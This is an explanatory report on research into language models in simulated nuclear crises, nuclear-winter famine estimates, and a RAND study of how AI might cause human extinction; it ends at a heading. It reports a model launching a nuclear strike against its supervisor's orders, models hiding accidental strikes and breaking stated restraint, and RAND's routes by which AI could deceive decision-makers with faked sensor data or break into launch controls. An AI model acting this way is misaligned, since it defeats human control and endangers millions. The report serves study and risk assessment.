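In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and reuses their design. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day every country picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another language model worked out the consequences.

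All five models that Rivera's team tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

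Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including some built to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

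### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three more recent models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The players led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and Beta had 347, but Beta had a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of a country's alliances, a race for rare minerals, and intelligence that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

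In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Territory then shifted towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a lead of five points won the game immediately.

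Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, even a verbal threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with something one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose move was replaced was informed that it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case.

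| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne told Axios, "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). In the explanations they wrote for their moves, all three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as an important line. But they crossed it fairly readily, and held back mainly from destroying the enemy's cities. Human leaders have refused to use nuclear weapons in war since 1945. If a government relied on advice from these models, the clear boundary between conventional and nuclear war might do less to keep a war limited.

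### What the "95 per cent" measures

News reports often said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one tactical weapon detonated in 20 of the 21 matches. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, also puts tactical nuclear use at 95 per cent of games.

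The figure, from Payne's paper, is the share of games in which at least one side reached "Limited Nuclear Use" or anything above it on his list of actions. Two of the actions above it are threats against the enemy's cities, which don't involve firing a weapon. Payne mentions three times when a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games and neither side used a nuclear weapon later, the share of games with an actual nuclear strike would still be very high, at 17 out of 21, or about 81 per cent.

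The paper also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made some kind of nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

Only the game GPT-5.2 played against itself never reached the nuclear-use level. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Although a high share of games involved nuclear use, the models chose it in a small share of their moves. The two sides made about 650 moves in total. According to an appendix, the models chose limited nuclear use or a more extreme option in 28 moves before the final turns. Even if every final move had been that extreme, the total would be about 70, or 11 per cent of all moves.

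### Three strategic wars, two by accident

Full strategic war happened three times, twice because of an accident. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 was losing and had been told that defeat would mean the end of its government. It ordered several tactical strikes on military targets in the disputed territory, which it described as "controlled", but the accident rule turned the order into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. In the other, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below full nuclear war, and the accident rule escalated it.

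Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an expected enemy attack. The scenario's premise was that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. A real leader who struck first could not count on surviving, because the enemy would probably still have submarines at sea. Gemini's choice shows that a model may act on a terrible premise without questioning it. Claude was more sceptical in the same scenario and began by pointing out that its intelligence might be wrong.

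At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Each model was told when its own move had been accidental, and Payne's instructions prompted it to consider telling the other side, but no model disclosed an accident. Some argued that the accident would help them by making them look reckless. The opposing models interpreted the accidents as deliberate attacks.

Payne set the probability of an accident, so the number of accidental wars doesn't show how often one would happen in reality. The models' silence after an accident is more informative, because an early admission that a strike was a mistake might be as valuable as the telephone call with which Indian and Pakistani commanders ended their fighting in May 2025. A government could still telephone its opponent itself, whatever its model advised, if it had time.

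### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Some games could run for up to 40 turns. Others ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and the side with more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sides that reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

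In games without a deadline, it usually promised restraint and kept its promise, and its opponents learned that they could safely exploit this. When there was a deadline, it often escalated sharply near the end, after its opponents had come to expect restraint. Claude and Gemini both lost games because they assumed it was bluffing.

Payne thinks training on human ratings may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but not completely opposed to it, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome its reluctance. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

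The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different and more frightening scenarios. In one, the player was told that its leaders faced prison or execution and that "all options must be considered". Whatever caused the change, a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another. An attack that threatens to destroy a country's missiles within half an hour combines a deadline with a threat to the country's survival, so a government could not assume that a model that was cautious in peacetime would stay cautious during such an attack.

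### Why no model gave ground

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The closest they came was returning all their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of moves. To de-escalate, models switched to a milder form of pressure.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on Rivera's study, noticed something similar in her own research. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told Politico, as quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

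The rules of his game offer a simpler explanation. A concession usually handed territory to the opponent, and territory decided who won. Deaths did not affect the score, and a player gained nothing by preserving peace. In the scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would drive away allies, invite new challenges or destroy the country. A person told to win the same game might never have conceded either, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

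The game also left out much of what deters real nuclear powers. It ended as soon as one side had a five-point lead, so a player that won with a nuclear strike faced no retaliation in the next turn.

This may help explain why nuclear threats worked so badly. A model had little reason to back down when doing so would lose it the game and a nuclear war would do it no other harm. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. King's College London's *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's summary for general readers, applies that figure to the use of tactical weapons, but in the paper it covers every nuclear move, including threats. For de-escalation after tactical use or anything higher, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

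The models in Payne's study did not use the concessions available to them, and this is the finding most relevant to the idea of a war that nobody can stop. It is a reason not to let a model decide when to make peace, but weak evidence that a model would refuse peace if it were instructed to value survival above victory. None of the games ended with both sides launching everything at once, although the rules allowed it.

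Other designs can produce less escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their AI players to escalate as Rivera's and Payne's had. But in their first game, two nuclear-armed countries with a long, bitter border dispute avoided war for several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in these games.

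### A test without a game to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by asking separate multiple-choice questions. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country has to decide how far to escalate. The rest are about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them.

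The researchers varied the country and added sentences about the danger it faced, which gave them 9,514 questions. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

For the escalation questions, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, compared with the 40 per cent expected from choosing at random. ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest.

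Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

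| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Jensen and colleagues introduced some of the variation deliberately, by using a setting that allows considerable randomness and by shuffling the order of the options each time. But people who use a chatbot for advice often see only one answer, and they may not realise that the next could be very different. Consistency would not make the advice safe either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

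The rate of nuclear answers also varied with the country being advised, averaging 31 per cent across the models for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, and China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first sometimes appeared in the models' responses.

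Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English.

The multiple-choice format also distorts the results. Only one of the five escalation options was peaceful, and the models could not ask for more information, consult allies or negotiate in private. In the arms-control questions, Gemini and GLM refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. But when the researchers let the models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

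### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

Payne's figure of 95 per cent for nuclear use is a share of whole games, while Jensen's figures of under 2 per cent are shares of single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that models became much safer.

| Chance of nuclear use in each decision | Chance of at least one use in 31 decisions |
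|---|---|
| 2% | 47% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 96% |

The table treats decisions as independent, but in a real crisis one strike can provoke another. It still shows how a model that rarely recommends nuclear weapons in any one decision could use them in most games.

Jensen's figure of 8 to 23 per cent includes all nuclear threats, while Payne's leaves out the milder ones. Payne's models could draw on earlier moves and played to beat an opponent, whereas Jensen's answered each question separately, with no opponent to beat. GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies.

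Payne's long sequence of decisions may be the more realistic test for a war that lasts weeks, because Jensen's questions could not show how a model would respond after several days of losses. But Payne's simulation automatically followed the model's advice each time, which a country's leaders would not do.

### Can users make the models more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter think these worries are exaggerated because ordinary users can make a model less aggressive. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested two ways to make it less aggressive.

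One was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other was to add an instruction of fewer than 50 words. They ran each version ten times and scored the countries' actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
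| Instruction to balance goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much lower temperature | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted worked best. The original version produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or about six across all ten runs. The version with the de-escalation instruction produced none. Telling the model what researchers know about escalation made little difference.

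The improvement is large for such a simple change, but six nuclear actions are too few to show how well the instruction would prevent rare disasters. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but more slowly. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals.

Another limit of their design, which matters more in a real crisis, is that the same model played every country, so every country received the calming instruction. In reality, a government could give that instruction only to its own model, and its enemy might tell a different model to win. The cautious model might then lose, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without deadlines against every rival willing to escalate further.

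Those losses reflect Payne's rules, and giving up some territory to avoid nuclear war would often be a good choice for a real country. But a military that tested its advisers in similar wargames might reject the cautious one. Competition could then favour aggressive models even if developers knew how to build restrained ones. A better test would also score a model on whether both countries survived.

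### From advice to decisions

There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep that decision. The simulations are therefore more relevant to the advice leaders receive than to the decision itself. A model might summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's response or write the first list of options, as AI systems have already done for conventional targets in Iran.

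A president who sees three options may never learn that the model produced a fourth, more peaceful one when somebody asked again. An official who wanted a nuclear threat on the list could also often get one by repeating the question, because DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 per cent of the escalation questions. The official could then present the threat as the computer's independent advice.

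Humans could still reject bad advice. They also know things about the consequences that these games leave out, fear for their families, and can telephone the enemy. But none of these studies measured whether people make better or worse nuclear decisions with a model's help, which matters more for the risk of war than what the model does alone.

Language models could also help governments prepare for a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests using AI to explore many ways a crisis might unfold, including where escalation tends to get out of control. Planners could run thousands of games cheaply and look for moves that often lead to disaster. But they would have to check the results against human players, or they might prepare for how language models behave instead of how their enemies do.

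## Climate and food models: how many people a nuclear war would kill

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 360 million people directly and leave more than 5 billion without food by the end of the second year. Most of those without food would live in countries that were not bombed. If the estimate is right, a great-power war could kill most of humanity.

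The estimate of deaths comes from a long series of calculations, from the choice of targets to the harvest in countries far from the war. Scientists broadly agree that soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the ground. They disagree about how much soot would get there, and they know little about how governments and farmers would respond.

### From explosions to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows may blow out some of these fires but also starts new ones among the damaged buildings. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends a powerful column of hot air and smoke upwards.

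How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most of it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above, has almost no rain to wash it out. Soot is dark, so sunlight heats it, and the warmed air carries it higher. In a 2007 simulation by Alan Robock and colleagues, about a quarter of the soot remained after ten years. In a more detailed model from 2019, the soot cleared sooner, but the first few years were even colder and drier.

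The soot blocks some sunlight, which lowers temperatures and reduces rainfall. Land cools within weeks, while the oceans cool more slowly and could take decades to recover after the sky clears. Frost and short growing seasons ruin crops, and the war cuts farmers off from fertiliser, fuel and spare parts. Countries that normally import food may find no sellers.

*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of nuclear winter to 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war could start huge forest fires. A year later, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan realised that burning cities would produce even more smoke, and called the result nuclear winter. The models of the time were crude. One Soviet simulation divided the atmosphere into just two layers and covered only 400 days. Research almost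 stopped after the Cold War, and resumed in 2007 with models that could simulate the atmosphere and oceans for a decade.

### The estimate of 5 billion deaths

Xia's team used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce after each of six hypothetical nuclear wars. They assumed that people would eat all the stored food within months, that international food trade would stop, and that each country would give half of its animal feed to livestock and half to people. Each country would then feed as many people as it could on about 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else would starve.

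The table gives results for the countries studied, which had 6.7 billion people in 2010. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the last war, bombs hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Warheads used on cities | Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
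| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

News reports often repeat the estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people. That estimate applies only to the two largest wars modeled between them, in which every warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons. The two countries have tested weapons with yields of 12 to 45 kilotons. They have about 360 warheads between them, so they could not fight the larger of the two wars, which uses 500, today. With 250 of the smaller warheads, the estimate is just under a billion deaths, which would still be by far the worst famine in history.

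The great-power war scenario also probably uses more warheads than a real war would. In it, 4,400 explode on cities and industrial areas, which is more than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed at the start of 2026. But a smaller war might not be proportionately less harmful. In the South Asian scenarios, doubling the number of 100-kiloton warheads from 250 to 500 raises the soot by only about a quarter, presumably because the first warheads hit the places with the most to burn.

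Some of the assumptions about food are pessimistic, particularly the complete end of trade, but others are optimistic. If a country can grow enough food for 40 per cent of its people, the model assumes that 40 per cent survive. If the country shared that food equally, everyone would get about 760 kilocalories a day, and nearly everyone might starve. Real countries would probably fall between these outcomes, with some people hoarding food and others fighting them for it. Robock and colleagues accept that people left without food would probably attack those who had some.

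They also list a good deal that the model leaves out:

- the breakdown of government, banking and transport
- shortages of seeds, fertiliser, fuel and machine parts
- extra ultraviolet light, because the heated soot would destroy part of the ozone layer
- radioactive contamination of people and food
- deaths after the second year, although harvests would stay poor for several more

Most of these would push the number of deaths up.

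### The dispute over soot

The main challenge comes from Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In 2018 they studied the smallest of the India-Pakistan war scenarios, with 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each. Robock and others had started their simulations with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, but Reisner's team also simulated the explosion and the fire. In their simulations, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it soon, and they found no nuclear winter.

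The two groups' climate models hardly differ. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Robock had assumed, their model produced a similar amount of cooling. The dispute is therefore about the fires, mainly how much fuel a modern city contains and how fiercely it would burn.

Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of place, an American suburb with far less fuel than the centre of a crowded South Asian city, and had given it too little time to grow into a firestorm. They also objected that other scientists could not easily get the data and code needed to repeat the calculation. Reisner's team defended its results. In 2020 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tried different amounts of fuel and found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on the amount.

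There is some direct evidence that city fires can send smoke into the stratosphere. Robock and colleagues say this happened after the bombing of Hiroshima and the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, and large forest fires have done it recently. But Hiroshima and San Francisco contained a lot of wood, and a modern city of concrete and steel might burn less well. Modern cities also contain plastics, fuel and furniture, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of this would burn under collapsed buildings.

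In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the historian Andrew Ross points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly warned of severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons shapes their judgement, and criticises them for not working with the civilian researchers. On the other side, Robock and several of his colleagues campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and are proud of their influence on the 2017 treaty that bans them. Knowing each side's interests doesn't settle how high smoke rises. The best remedy would be for each group to simulate the other's fires.

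A great-power war might cause a terrible famine even if the soot estimate is much too high. Soot spreads around the world, so its effect on harvests depends much more on the amount than on which countries fought. If the war sent up a tenth of the soot that Xia's team assumed, or 15 million tonnes, the famine would resemble the one in the second row of the table, with about 900 million people short of food. If it sent up a thirtieth, about 250 million would be short of food, fewer than the bombs had killed. Reisner's team did not study a war of this size, which would involve larger warheads and many more kinds of city, so we can't judge from their result which of these amounts of soot is closest to the truth.

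### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that the US Congress requested. The committee described four wars for other scientists to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate deaths for any of the four. Congress had not asked it to consider radioactive fallout.

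The National Academies committee thought many earlier studies had assumed too large a war. A country would probably keep about half of its warheads in reserve in case it had to fight another enemy. Military planners would also aim mostly at targets outside cities, and a strike on a missile silo surrounded by wheat fields produces much less soot than a strike on a city. But many military targets, such as ports, airfields and command centres, are in or near cities, and leaders who had already lost their own cities might not follow the plan.

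The table summarises what the committee found at each step.

| Step | How well scientists understand it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | Poorly | Leaders' choices, the time of year, the weather |
| Fires | Poorly | What cities contain, how rubble burns, whether firefighters could help |
| Rising smoke | Partly | The heat of the fire, how much soot rain removes on the way up |
| Climate | Relatively well | The size and make-up of soot particles, clouds, the response of the oceans |
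| Plants and animals | Poorly | The effects of sudden cooling, since most research is on slow warming |
| Food, trade and society | Very poorly | Hoarding, export bans, migration, how well governments would cope |

Uncertainty accumulates with each step. If the fire model is wrong, the climate model starts with the wrong amount of soot, and the crop model then gets the wrong temperatures. Some errors might cancel out, but nobody can count on this.

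Plants in some dry regions could grow more, because cooler soil loses less water, while forests and farms in the north would suffer from a shorter growing season. In the worst simulations, marine plants get up to 50 per cent less of the light they need. But the ocean would also mix more as it cooled and bring nutrients to the surface, which could help some of them.

Economic models are even less suited to the problem. As the National Academies explain, most assume that markets stay close to balance and adjust gradually, so they cannot represent a month in which half the world's ports close. Xia's team made the calculation possible by assuming that trade stopped. Their figure therefore describes one possible response to the war, and other responses might save many people or kill more.

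According to the National Academies, the committee's main recommendation was that American agencies support systematic comparisons in which different teams simulate the same war with different models. Climate scientists have compared global warming models this way for decades. In 2027, a UN panel is due to publish its own study of the effects of nuclear war. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, while the United States abstained.

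Leaving out fallout matters most for a war against military targets. To destroy a buried silo, an attacker must explode a warhead at or near the ground, which throws up radioactive dust. A war that spared cities would produce less soot but could spread more radiation. Robock's group expects the worst radiation to stay near the targets and famine to kill many more people than radiation. That is probably right for a war against cities, but neither the group nor the committee has tested it.

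### Targets, pauses and the fear of famine

These results suggest that the death toll depends heavily on how far a nuclear war goes. The committee expects the fighting to last for days or weeks, with pauses after the first explosions. Leaders who stopped during an early pause, with a few dozen military bases destroyed, would avoid most of the soot. In Xia's figures, the largest war kills about 5 billion more people than the smallest. Automated forces that retaliated within minutes could remove those pauses, which is a stronger reason to worry about a flash war than its first-day death toll.

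AI might also change the targets. Pimpale expects it to make precise attacks on silos possible, and these would start fewer fires in cities. The victim might still retaliate against cities, because it would have little reason to fire at silos that were already empty.

In the 1980s Sagan argued that nuclear winter made a first strike irrational even if it worked perfectly, because smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Researchers now call this self-assured destruction. In the bargaining model, it adds a loss from war that no missile defence or robot army could prevent, and the countries most likely to fight would suffer it most. In the largest war in the table, the United States, Russia and China each lose more than 90 per cent of their people to hunger.

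Nuclear winter can deter leaders only if they believe it would happen. Mikhail Gorbachev called the Soviet and American research "a great stimulus" to act, and Ronald Reagan spoke in 1985 about the year without a summer that followed a 19th-century volcanic eruption. Robock's group thinks awareness of nuclear winter has helped prevent nuclear war since then, but admits that it cannot measure the effect. Other factors also explain the end of the arms race, and Ross thinks Reagan's government took the danger much less seriously than Gorbachev did. A government would fear famine less if it planned to hit only silos, if it accepted the Los Alamos results, or if it no longer needed its people and could keep its own leaders fed.

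### Could people still feed themselves?

The coldest weather would come two or three years after the war, which would leave a little time to prepare. The world normally stores several months' supply of food. Slaughtering most livestock would provide meat at first and free a lot of grain, because animals eat far more food than they produce. Xia's team tested some of these measures. In the largest war they modeled, eating all the food that households now waste would feed another 260 million people, but more than 5 billion would still go hungry.

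Fishing could not make up for the lost food. In a separate study of the largest war, Scherrer and colleagues found that catches would fall by about 30 per cent. If countries fished harder, catches would rise briefly and then drop by about 70 per cent. Well-managed fisheries would do better, because more fish would be in the sea when the war began.

Farmers could also move hardy crops such as wheat and potatoes towards the equator, where it would still be warm enough to grow them. Robock's group doubts that farmers could do this in time, because they would have only months to find seed, fertiliser and workers, and many would have no experience of the new crops.

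Other researchers have studied foods that need little sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed, vegetables from simple greenhouses, and protein from microbes grown on natural gas in factories. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* uses such foods to plan balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the sky. The diets look feasible in theory, but they depend on factories, electricity and shipping that a nuclear war might destroy. Most of these foods are also produced only on a small scale, and factories that opened three years after the war would be too late to save people who ran out of food in the first winter.

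Rivers and colleagues concluded in 2024 that rapid adaptation, food aid and continued trade could prevent many, possibly all, of the famine deaths. This contradicts Xia's conclusion less directly than it seems to, because Xia's team calculated what would happen if countries did very little and refused to trade, while Rivers's team calculated what countries could achieve if they cooperated. Neither study shows which response is more likely.

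The effect of trade is easiest to see in the smallest war. Xia's team found that 255 million people would go hungry if trade stopped. In 2020, Jägermeyr and colleagues modelled the same amount of soot but allowed trade to continue. World production of the main crops fell by about 12 per cent in a single year, four times the largest drop on record, but reserves and imports made up for most of the loss in the first year. Shortages then spread, and by the fifth year 71 countries with 1.3 billion people had lost more than a fifth of their maize and wheat.

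Recent history gives little reason to expect countries to share food. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, a small shortage in peacetime, several governments banned exports to protect their own consumers, which raised prices for everyone else. After a nuclear war, sea ice could also block some ports that never freeze now, including ports on the Yellow Sea, and the banks that handle payments for food might no longer exist.

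A few countries could probably feed themselves without any trade. Robock and colleagues name Argentina, Australia and New Zealand, which export much of their food and could keep it for their own people. These countries are also far from the likely targets, and the surrounding ocean would reduce the cooling. The New Zealand study *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia, and examines which frost-resistant crops the country could rely on. It does not count the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which could feed people while farmers switched crops.

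These countries would still have serious problems. They import medicines, machinery and much of their fuel, and farms without diesel may not be able to harvest their crops. Many refugees might arrive by sea. An enemy might also attack Australia because it hosts American military facilities, although nobody does in Xia's scenarios. But people have farmed with less machinery for most of history, and these countries would have far more food per person than anyone else.

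### The distance from extinction

In the worst case that Xia's team modelled, about 80 per cent of the world's population starves. Adding all the direct deaths brings the total to about 85 per cent and leaves roughly a billion people alive, about as many as lived in 1800. Even if 99 per cent of these survivors died in the following years, about 10 million people would remain.

The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* likewise judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. This fits the pattern of harm, since cold and hunger would be worst in the north and in countries that import their food, and each death would leave one fewer person to feed. Extinction would require the last and most remote groups to be as likely to die as the first.

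Arden Koehler's objection that people would stop fighting before they had killed everyone is less reassuring here, because soot would keep causing deaths after the war ended. But the soot would fall out of the sky over a decade or so, and beyond a certain thickness, adding more would make little difference to how much light reaches the ground. Countries could therefore build larger arsenals without making the famine proportionally worse.

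For the worst modelled war to cause extinction, something would also have to kill everyone in Argentina, Australia, New Zealand and every other place where some food still grew. The models omit several effects that might add to the deaths there. Farms could fail without fertiliser and fuel, ultraviolet light could damage crops in the most severe wars, and refugees or starving neighbours could bring fighting and disease. It is hard to see how these effects would kill everyone, since they would weaken as the population fell, and some communities already live without imported fuel or fertiliser.

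Extinction would be more plausible if a second cause of death could reach people who had survived the first. An engineered disease released during the war might do this, particularly once hospitals and laboratories had stopped working. Autonomous weapons might also do it if they kept searching for people after the governments that launched them were gone, though they would need fuel, repairs and a way to cross oceans. Either would be a much greater threat to a hungry, scattered population than to the present one.

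## Extinction scenarios and expert forecasts

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, RAND, 2025) examines whether an AI system that set out to kill every human being could succeed. It does not estimate how likely an AI system is to have this goal, and it excludes outcomes such as the collapse of society or the death of most people.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how a team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team suspected that people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI system to wipe out with any tool it might have. It tested this against nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, working out in each case what it would take to kill the last survivors.

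### What the RAND team found

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, radiation and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Attacks on the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

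The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three ways the RAND team thought AI might cause a nuclear launch. A government might give AI a role in the launch decision, AI might deceive the decision-makers with propaganda or faked sensor data, or AI might break into the control systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the team concluded that strict safeguards rule out an AI-caused launch "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision.

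The team's reassurance about nuclear weapons therefore rests partly on safeguards, which a government could weaken within a few years, and partly on the limits on what the weapons can destroy, which would be much slower to change.

The team could not rule out extinction from disease, but noted that some communities would isolate themselves and an attacker would have to reach them separately.

Climate manipulation came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Someone would have to produce them on that scale while hiding the purpose from every government. The team called this a true extinction threat but could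 not say what AI would contribute to it.

An AI system would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

1. the goal of causing extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, though he accepts that someone might build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

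A great-power war could make two of these much easier to obtain. Governments at war willingly give their military systems weapons and already expect secrecy from the people who build those systems, so an AI system would need less deception to get help. But war would not give the system a reason to kill everyone or end its dependence on human workers. The team also concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. Governments fighting over territory or power do not seek extinction, which is evidence that escalation alone would not cause it.

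### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

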